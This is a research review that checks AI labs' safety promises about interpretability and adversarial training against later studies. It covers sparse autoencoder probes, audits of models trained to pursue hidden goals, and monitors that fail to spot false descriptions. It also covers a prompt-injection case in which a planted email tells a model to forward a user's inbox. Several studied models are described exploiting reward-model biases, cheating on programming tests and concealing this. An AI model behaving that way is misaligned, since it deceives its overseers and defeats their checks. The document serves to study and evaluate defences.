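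| OpenAI, GPT-4 features, 2024 | "practically useful for monitoring and steering language model behaviors" | OpenAI, for its frontier models | "In the short term" | None | "We hope" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope, 2024 | "has the potential to help the field build more robust systems" | Safety researchers | None | None | "Has the potential" |
| Kohli and colleagues, DeepMind, 2019 | "catch rare failure cases before deploying a model" | Developers of safety-critical systems | None | None | "If" the search is efficient |
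| OpenAI, unforeseen attacks, 2019 | "researchers developing adversarially robust models will use our methodology" | Researchers who build defences | None | A robustness score | "We hope" |
| Redwood Research, injury filter, 2022 | "progress towards techniques that may substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment" | Future developers of very capable AI | None | None | "May" |
| OpenAI, instruction hierarchy, 2024 | "drastically increases robustness" | Makers and users of AI applications | Already achieved | None | None |
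| Google DeepMind, Gemini safeguards, 2025 | "make attacks much harder, costlier, and more complex for adversaries" | Gemini users | None | None | "Our goal" |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Atlas, 2025 | "discover and patch real-world agent exploits before they're weaponized in the wild" | Atlas users | Under way | None | "Helps us" |

OpenAI's page on the instruction hierarchy consists of the paper's abstract, which reports a finding about GPT-3.5 and makes no prediction. That leaves eleven announcements that fully count as safety promises.

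### Dates, measures and probabilities

None of the twelve announcements gave a date or a probability, and only one gave a measure. Anyone scoring the promises as forecasts therefore has to supply nearly all of the resolution criteria afterwards.

Four of the announcements mentioned time, but only vaguely. OpenAI came closest to a schedule in its announcement about GPT-4. It hoped that in the short term the features would be useful for monitoring and steering models, and it planned to test this on its frontier models. It also hoped that interpretability would one day give strong assurances about how powerful models behave. The planned test is easier to check than anything else in the interpretability announcements, because OpenAI either ran it or did not. But "short term" could mean six months or three years, so anyone who wants to call the promise broken has to choose a deadline. Labs have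 set dated goals elsewhere, including one for 2027 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one by OpenAI's Superalignment team, but they left such dates out of these research announcements.

The only measure is Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), a score that OpenAI introduced in 2019. To calculate it, a researcher distorts images in a way that was not used in the model's training, for example by adding artificial fog, and averages the model's accuracy over several strengths of distortion. The researcher then compares this average with that of a model trained on that distortion. If a model trained without fog recognises 30% of the images and a fog-trained model recognises 60%, the first has a UAR of about 50. A score near 100 means that the model is about as accurate on the distorted images as a model trained on that distortion.

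UAR is a good measure because it tests resistance to attacks nobody planned for, which is what adversarial training most needs. OpenAI found that training against one distortion often gave little protection against others and sometimes made models more vulnerable to them. OpenAI did not predict what score future models would reach. It hoped other researchers would use the method but did not say how many. A stricter coder could reasonably decide that none of the promises came with a measure.

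The other announcements give plenty of numbers, but these describe results already obtained. OpenAI scored each of its explanations of GPT-2's neurons by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI could have forecast how much that share would rise by a certain year, but a high score would not have shown that the hoped-for benefit had arrived. OpenAI pointed out that its explanations describe a correlation between text and activity and could fail on unfamiliar text, and that the technique was far from revealing dishonesty. A direct measure of the promise would have been something like the number of safety problems found this way before release.

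A researcher who has just found a new way to look inside a model may have no idea when it will be useful, so the lack of dates and measures does not mean that the labs were hiding anything.

### From the research to the benefit

Some of the promised benefits were one step away from the research, and others were three or four. Google DeepMind's safeguards for Gemini were in a product when the company announced them, so users would benefit if the safeguards worked. For Gemma Scope, other researchers first had to use the tools for more ambitious work. That work then had to lead to sturdier systems, safeguards against false statements by models, or protection from deceptive agents, and developers had to adopt the results. Google DeepMind said this further research "has the potential" to bring these benefits, so the promise would hold even if Gemma Scope itself contributed little.

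The chain from research to promised safety benefit is longest for Redwood. Its researchers chose the project by imagining colleagues at a company building extremely capable AI and asking what those colleagues would most want to have. They used injuries in stories to represent catastrophes, because both are failures that should never happen even once. Redwood described the work as progress towards techniques that may reduce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but pursues other aims once it has the chance. It thought that training on specific failures would lower the risk of an AI takeover, but was unsure by how much. It had higher hopes for more advanced versions that did not yet exist. Nobody could check such a promise within a few years. Redwood later added a note to the post saying its tone had been too positive for the results.

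A promise that depends on a long chain of steps is hard to refute, but it is also less likely to come true. If a benefit depends on four steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the benefit is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A reader who finds every step plausible can easily overestimate the chance of the benefit.

Most of the interpretability promises depend on developers using what they learn. In *Mapping the Mind*, Anthropic listed five possible uses. Developers might monitor models for deceiving users, steer them away from bias, remove dangerous subjects, see how other safety training changes a model internally, or check for problems that remain after ordinary training and testing. These are more concrete than the opening promise of making models safer, so a scorer would do better to use them, although they would count as separate promises, which makes it easier for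 at least one to come true.

The activation atlases came with some evidence that they were already useful. By looking inside a network to see how it told woks from frying pans, the researchers noticed that it associated woks with noodles. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture then fooled it 45% of the time. This real flaw resembles the false associations that cause unfair decisions. But finding one flaw in a research model fulfills only a small part of what OpenAI promised without hedging, which was that a better understanding of networks would let people find weaknesses as AI moved into sensitive uses.

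### How the labs hedged

Eight of the twelve announcements used a word of hope, aim or possibility, such as "hope", "goal" or "could". Kohli and colleagues wrote that developers could catch rare failures before release if an automated search could efficiently find the worst input for a model. That condition is hard to meet because a search that finds nothing may have been too weak, and they warned that testing against a weak attacker gives a false sense of security. The promise had some support from the start, since their own searches took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether.

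The remaining three announcements had no real hedge in the quoted sentence, but two of them describe current work or finished results. Only the activation atlases came with an unhedged statement about the future. Interpretability researchers at the labs were more careful in later announcements, using "eventually", "could" and "has the potential" instead of "will". Six announcements from three companies are too few to establish a trend, and their authors differ. But Chris Olah, who co-wrote the OpenAI post in 2019, also co-wrote Anthropic's much more guarded 2024 paper.

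An announcement can hedge its main promise and still make a much bolder statement. In the announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic only hoped that features would eventually help to monitor and steer models. But it also said that, for the first time, it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. This forecast is more informative than the hope because it implies that the technique would work on large models if the engineering problems were solved. Seven months later, Anthropic had found features in a large model, but its researchers also listed limitations that they called fundamental and thought would take new research to overcome. The forecast was therefore right about finding features but too optimistic about interpreting the model as a whole.

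In recent announcements about adversarial training, companies hedge differently. They sound fairly sure that the work helps, but they limit how much they promise. Google DeepMind wrote that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers might still find new weaknesses. OpenAI's stated goal for Atlas, as quoted by ITPro, was to teach agents to ignore planted instructions and better resist newly discovered attacks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the company compared prompt injection to online scams and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever fully solve the problem. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that this concession raised doubts about whether agents could ever work safely across the open web.

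These limits make the promises more believable, but also easy to keep. Any drop in the success rate of attacks makes attacks "harder", and the Gemini announcement set no minimum. Google DeepMind also found that several defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but much worse once the attacker could adapt to them. Resolution criteria for such a promise should therefore require a minimum improvement against an adaptive attacker. Otherwise, a company could meet them with a defence that real attackers would soon get around.

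Some research was announced on two pages, only one of which made a safety promise. Google published its own post on the activation atlases research, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), which described a similar flaw, a network that mistook a baseball for part of a great white shark. Carter hoped the atlases would help make machine learning more accessible and interpretable, but did not mention safety. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) also has two pages, a short one with an abstract and no safety promise, and the longer post quoted in the table. In both cases the sample uses the page with the promise, so it overstates how often labs attach one to their research.

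### Two announcements and their papers

*Mapping the Mind* summarises *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a much longer paper by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). Anthropic expressed its hope for safer models in the post's first paragraph, but did not mention until near the end that somebody still had to show that the features could improve safety. The paper's introduction warns against reading too much into the existence of features for lying or power-seeking, because a model can know about lies without telling them. Templeton and colleagues state later in the paper that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", and say they hope it will encourage others to find out.

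The post and the paper agree on the facts but differ in emphasis. The post opens with the claim that a discovery could make AI safer, while the paper opens with the caveat that the safety findings were very preliminary.

The post also leaves out details that would help a reader judge the promise. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but roughly 65% of them were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). That leaves about 12 million, so the post's "millions of features" was accurate. A more important omission is a small comparison with linear probes, an alternative that takes less computation. In a few cases, the researchers built a probe from the same handful of examples used to find a feature. They could not make sense of what the probes responded to, and most failed to steer the model as intended. This only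 partly answers Casper's complaint that the paper lacked comparisons with other methods, because probes normally learn from many more examples, and Templeton and colleagues left open whether the features' advantage would matter in practice.

The differences are greater for the instruction hierarchy, a method Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. It handles conflicts between instructions from different sources. Suppose a developer has told a model to manage a user's email, and one of the emails contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Models often treated both instructions as equally important. Wallace and colleagues had another model write many such attacks, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the planted instruction. They also included harmless requests from users, such as asking for a reply in Spanish, so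 that the model would not learn to ignore everyone but the developer.

OpenAI's page describes the result as a drastic increase in robustness with minimal loss of standard capabilities. The paper reports improvements of up to 63% on the main tests and more than 30% against jailbreaks, which had not been part of the training. It also reports that the trained model did worse on two tests of harmless requests, including one with requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had designed these two tests to be difficult and did not expect ordinary users to notice a change.

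Unlike OpenAI's page, the paper contains forecasts. Wallace and colleagues were confident that collecting much more training data could dramatically improve the model and help it judge better when to refuse. They also thought their current models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks". They planned more explicit adversarial training and wanted to study whether language models could ever be robust enough for agents in high-stakes work. A scorer who used only the page would record a success and no promise, and would miss the prediction about more data and the open question about high-stakes agents, the use that matters most for safety.

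## Controlled tests of interpretability

The interpretability announcements mostly promised help with monitoring models for known dangers and auditing them for unknown ones. Since 2025, researchers have run many tests of whether interpretability tools do this better than simpler methods. At first they mainly tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the subject of four of the six announcements in the sample.

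### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually reveal something as elusive as deception, SAEs should already be able to do something that other methods could not. They picked a task on which they expected SAEs to do well. A linear probe weighs thousands of numbers at once, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE features, each standing for a recognisable concept, should pick up fewer of these patterns and work better on unfamiliar inputs.

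The team trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others innocuous, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and innocuous versions. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing.

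They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

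Part of the reason is that SAEs lose information. When the team trained a linear probe on SAE-reconstructed activations, the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues warned against reading too much into one task. In hindsight they were unsure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the linear probe, because "harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many concepts that no small set of features can capture. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the probe benefited from a correction that an SAE feature had prompted. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. The team corrected the data, which kept the probe from learning the same false cue. Even so, the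 experiment and similar results from other groups persuaded them to lower the priority of basic SAE research.

One of those results came from a much broader comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods on each task, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and then uses it on fresh data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the practitioner's results. Choosing the method on validation data guards against the easy mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the final test.

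With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without the option. The researchers then created conditions in which they thought SAEs might help. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On eight tasks, they also changed the test data so that it no longer resembled the training data. SAE probes did not improve average performance under any of these conditions. In one failure, an SAE feature that recognised English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99 dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it responded to the English phrase.

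Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak comparison can make SAEs look good. Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes using features from the whole prompt, instead of only its last token, had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which those probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could use the whole prompt too.

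These results count against the hope that SAEs would improve monitoring. They are still encouraging for monitoring itself, because a linear probe, which needs little compute, detected harmful intent almost perfectly. Linear probes are older than SAEs, so SAE announcements get no credit for that result, even when credit is given leniently.

### Why discovery is different

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought probing experiments were a poor test of SAEs, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts, with nothing missing, might not produce better probes. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a clear gap in probe performance still suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, and that if SAEs were such an advance, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

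Detection tests favour linear probes because a probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the property being detected. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without those labels, so its features may match slightly different concepts.

If nobody knows what to look for, there are no such examples, but researchers can still read through the active SAE features and notice one that doesn't belong. The DeepMind team found the question marks this way, and they doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone unless they had inspected the data by hand.

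Simpler methods can also lead to discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Most of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. An ordinary probe flagged the same kind of errors, although the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, an SAE feature revealed that AI-written text tended to end with a full stop and human text with a space. The researchers could have found this with an ordinary probe by looking at which words and symbols it responded to most.

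In both cases, the researchers noticed the problem through the SAE before checking whether a simpler method would have worked. A problem is easier to find the second time, so these checks probably understate how much the SAE helped. However, the problems were mislabelled sentences and stray punctuation, which are very different from dangerous behaviour.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Anthropic's 2025 experiment with hidden objectives came closer to the promise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, the graders used in chatbot training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. The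 finished model added chocolate to recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor to get higher scores from a reward model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This is good evidence that auditors can uncover a concealed goal, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because four teams are too few to separate the contribution of each tool and much of the useful evidence came from outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the successful interpretability tools helped auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Marks, the experiment's lead author, later listed searching that data by meaning among the simple methods that had worked unexpectedly well.

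Other researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the game many times. Agents with an SAE could succeed when the SAE's training data included the invented documents, and failed when it did not. This raised the concern that the SAE was working as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, which may not exist for a flaw that arose by accident.

### Tools that answer in words

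Two newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model turns activations h into a written description z, and another is trained to rebuild h from z alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt version. A description therefore scores well if it contains enough information to recover the activations, even if some of it is false.

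Activation oracles did well in their first tests. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried them on models trained to keep secrets or to give harmful advice on a narrow subject. When models hinted at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four tasks, oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that only prompt the model. But the oracles often guessed wrong without showing doubt, and simple prompting worked well for detecting made-up facts.

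Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders by having AI agents investigate the model with the hidden objective without access to its training data. Anthropic reports that agents found the objective 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder did not lead agents to many more of the model's odd habits, but it helped them recognise what the habits had in common. For example, an agent would ask for a recipe and get one with chocolate, and the tool's description of the model's activations would mention known biases of reward models.

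This is the clearest success for interpretability in these experiments because the agents had no documents to search, but they still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also had an advantage over ordinary auditors, because they read activations from a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer yielded no mention of reward models. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they did well without the autoencoder, and adding it did not improve their results.

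### Comparison with questioning the model

A tool that reads activations is worth using only if it reveals more than questioning the model does. *AuditBench* offers the broadest comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, given one extra tool at a time, made 16 attempts to identify each model's planted behaviour and could name ten suspected behaviours per attempt.

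With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a second AI system to write many varied prompts, such as ones that made the model continue plain text or write the user's side of a conversation. These tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and no interpretability tool did as well. On the models that were easiest to audit, five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. This is discouraging, because interpretability should be most valuable when a model has been trained not to disclose its behaviour. The prompting tools were also less effective on those models, and on the hardest group no tool of any kind gained more than 2.1 points.

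SAEs did help in one case. Chat alone exposed a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts, and adding SAEs raised that to eight. But the count was 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two prompting tools. Part of the problem was that the investigator used its evidence poorly. When it examined a model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, yet it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, so a more capable one might get more out of the same tools.

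A more direct comparison suggests that a model's activations can contain information that the model does not report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess an author's age, native language or historical period from a piece of writing. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, Qwen guessed more accurately from an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations than from the writing itself.

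However, Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than either. Anyone auditing a small model could therefore show the text to a more capable model instead of using the autoencoder. This isn't possible when the audited model is the most capable available, but such a model may also be able to report more of what it has picked up when asked.

The best argument for reading a model's activations instead of asking it questions is that a deceptive model could lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder's descriptions may be honest even when the model's own answers would not be, because the autoencoder's training rewards complete descriptions. They did not compare these descriptions with the model's answers to a follow-up question. They found that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. Broad themes were more reliable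 than details, and claims that recurred from one token to the next were more often true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which a monitoring model compared true descriptions of activations with false ones. The model chose the true description in all 320 comparisons when the false one described a different conversation. When the false one was a fluent version of the true description with one, two or four claims made false, the model chose the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, not much better than guessing.

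More training does not necessarily solve this. Bazzani and Mossing found that after early gains, the reconstruction of activations kept improving while the descriptions became less informative about some things, including the methods a model had used to solve mathematics problems. Activation oracles have a related weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. The answer may be correct, but an auditor could have got it by reading the conversation.

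### From finding to fixing

Several announcements also promised better control over models, but most of these tests end once someone has found the problem. The evidence on control is mixed. In earlier work cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, suppressing SAE features removed knowledge of biological weapons less effectively than other methods. It worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing one narrow type of code when labelled examples were scarce.

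Marks and colleagues had also used SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier that read biographies. This was impressive because they did not need labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words also did well. Marks thought this showed that the task was easier than it had seemed, but did not refute the idea that interpretability could fix problems for which such examples are hard to collect.

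### Planted and natural flaws

Researchers plant flaws because they need to know the right answer to score an audit. But training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave an unusually clear trace. For the models that hid a secret word, a good strategy was to look at the activations just before the model's reply and pick out any concept that was absent from the conversation. Natural flaws may be more diffuse, so success with planted flaws probably overstates how well the tools would work on an ordinary model.

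In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran open models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for surprising responses. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of random numbers that a piece of code would produce. The code had inputs named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the upper limit. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error dropped from 26 of 30 responses to one.

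The researchers ran many such experiments to collect a set of prompt changes with known effects. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would greatly alter the behaviour. Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models studied. Replacing Opus with models from OpenAI and Google gave the same result, as did allowing more use of the tools.

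The tools changed some predictions, but misleading outputs cancelled out the helpful ones. The outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The cause of a natural flaw is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so no out-of-place concept reveals it.

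An interpretability tool has helped explain at least one naturally occurring flaw. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

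Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this required the tool. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The true cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by one model and six of ten by the other. Three other published cases gave similar or better results. An auditor with five plausible explanations still has to determine which is right, but the tools did not help in the prediction test, which measured something close to that.

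The test with natural behaviour has the opposite bias from tests with planted flaws, which may be unrealistically easy to read. It includes only behaviour that someone can explain by editing the prompt, so an auditor could run the edit instead of looking inside the model. It also barred the tools from altering activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment itself. It leaves out questions that no clean edit may be able to answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected it was being tested. Interpretability could still prove useful for such questions, but neither test design can show that it does. Tests with planted flaws rely on known answers, and nobody would have one for a goal that a capable model had developed and concealed on its own.

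## Controlled tests of adversarial training

Adversarial training is easier to test than interpretability, because an attack on a model either works or fails. But a model can resist the attacks used in its training and still fail against others, so the tests have to show which other attacks it resists. Researchers have studied adversarial training longest in image classifiers, where they can state exactly what an attacker may do.

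### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the objective on which later work has built:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, θ stands for the model's settings and L for how wrong the model is. The altered input is now a picture x, with correct label y, plus a change δ. The attacker chooses δ from a set S of permitted changes to maximize L (the inner max). The developer then chooses θ to minimize the average of that maximum over all pictures (the outer min, with E as the average).

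In the most common test, S contains every change that moves each colour value in the picture by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people usually don't notice. If the loss is small even for the worst change in S, no attack within S can fool the model. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, and it depends on finding the worst change.

Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a search that starts from a random change and improves it in small steps. To check the approximation, they restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several pictures. The searches found different changes, but almost equally damaging ones. They took this as evidence that other attacks of the same general type would not find much more damaging changes.

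Networks trained against a quick attack that takes a single large step learned to cope with that attack's predictable results but had no resistance to the repeated search. Training against the repeated search worked much better. On handwritten digits, a network trained this way still classified 89% of the pictures correctly under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, the figure was 46%.

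Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory" but expected larger networks to improve it. They wrote that their findings suggested "secure neural networks are within reach". CIFAR-10 has since become the standard dataset for measuring progress toward that goal.

### The CIFAR-10 record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under attack. It uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The table gives the best result from each year with a new record. The 2025 result comes from a paper outside the leaderboard.

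| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 (not on the leaderboard) | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The original finding held up well. AutoAttack is a tougher test than the one Mądry and colleagues used, but their entry scored less than two percentage points lower on it. Many rival ideas did not hold up, and four defences published in 2019 and 2020 score below 2% on the leaderboard, hardly better than no defence.

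Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020, but by only eight in the next four years. The 2024 model fails on 26% of attacked pictures, compared with 56% for the 2018 model. Larger networks helped, as Mądry and colleagues had predicted, and so did artificial training pictures, of which the 2024 model used 300 million. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed that model first on the leaderboard. The higher figure for 2025 comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, in which Wu, Song and colleagues used a different type of network and trained it for much longer.

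A score of 100% is not a fair target, because some attacks change a picture so much that people misread it too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had three members of their team label the 2,629 altered pictures that their 2024 model got wrong. These three were right about 64% of the time. If people would also recognise every picture that the model got right, human accuracy would be about 90%.

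The human estimate is rough and probably too high, because it assumes that people would make no mistakes on 7,371 pictures they never looked at. The attack was also designed to fool the model, so one aimed at human eyes might have fooled people more often. Bartoldson and colleagues then removed 727 pictures that no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The model's score rose to 79% and the human estimate to 96%, which left the gap at about 17 points.

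From more than 200 training runs, they also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% as training scaled up, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times as many as their record model needed, and would take 25,000 of the best chips available at the time about 3,000 years. The forecast assumes the training methods of 2024, and better methods could make it obsolete. The 2025 result is only 1.3 points above the 2024 record, which does not suggest a breakthrough.

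Over nine years, the research has made progress, raising robust accuracy from zero to about three-quarters. But developers still don't have a secure classifier, even for small photographs and a precisely defined attacker.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The 2024 model is only about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered pictures than the leaderboard's model without adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, argues that papers on robust models rarely show the full loss of accuracy, because they leave out the accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, those classifiers reach 99.5%, while the 98 robust models in Bunzel's comparison average 87.5%.

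That 12-point gap overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary classifiers often have better designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a closely related design. The average gap shrank to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These averages include many early models, and the gap has narrowed over time. Still, the lower accuracy affects every user, even when no one is attacking and the protection isn't needed.

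### Attacks outside the training set

The leaderboard tests models on the same kind of change that most of them trained on. Its results therefore show that resistance carries over to new ways of searching within S, but they are little evidence of resistance to changes outside S. Real attackers have no reason to keep to its limit of eight steps of brightness.

Resistance weakens quickly outside those limits. The digit classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues withstood changes up to the size used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply soon after that. Some decline is expected, because larger changes are harder for any model. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) provides a better test, because it compares models trained at different attack strengths. The most accurate model against each attack strength was nearly always the one trained at that strength.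 A developer who has to guess an attack's strength is therefore likely to train for the wrong one.

Adversarial training can also fail to protect models against kinds of change they did not train on. When OpenAI introduced its test of unforeseen attacks in 2019, the researchers warned that training and testing on small pixel changes could give a misleading sense of robustness. Recent work supports this warning. In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, extra adversarial training helped classifiers cope with changes in the structure of a picture but not with changes in its colours. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models resisted mainly the attacks they had trained on. The researchers had a reason to stress this weakness because they were promoting a rival defence, but their result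 fits the rest of the evidence.

The obvious remedy is to train on several kinds of attack at once. This makes a model resist more kinds of attack, but it usually resists each one less well than if it had trained on that kind alone. So far, adversarial training has protected image classifiers against the kinds of attack developers specified, so the protection has depended on specifying the right ones.

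### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research took on a harder problem, because nobody can write down the set S for language. Its filter was given three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to block the fourth if it described someone being injured. The researchers aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through.

Ziegler and colleagues first trained a filter on about 166,000 labelled examples from fan fiction. They then improved it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote examples that fooled the filter. In the second, another language model paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed an ordinary example from the training set for each adversarial one they added.

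| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They don't overlap, so adversarial training almost certainly made the filter harder to fool. Contractors needed about twice as long to fool it, whether or not they used the tool. The training also didn't make the filter worse at its ordinary task. But a contractor could still fool it in under an hour, so it was far from never failing.

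The random sample shows no improvement, but it was too small to reliably detect one. The first filter missed only two injuries, which left almost no room for improvement, and with so few failures, chance alone could hide a severalfold change. To measure such rare failures properly, people would have to label a far larger sample.

The project's most impressive number had little to do with adversarial training. An earlier version of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues reported that filtering cut the share of injurious sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The filter achieved this before it was trained on any adversarial examples, because the researchers had set it to block anything even slightly suspicious. Raters found the surviving sentences about as good as unfiltered ones.

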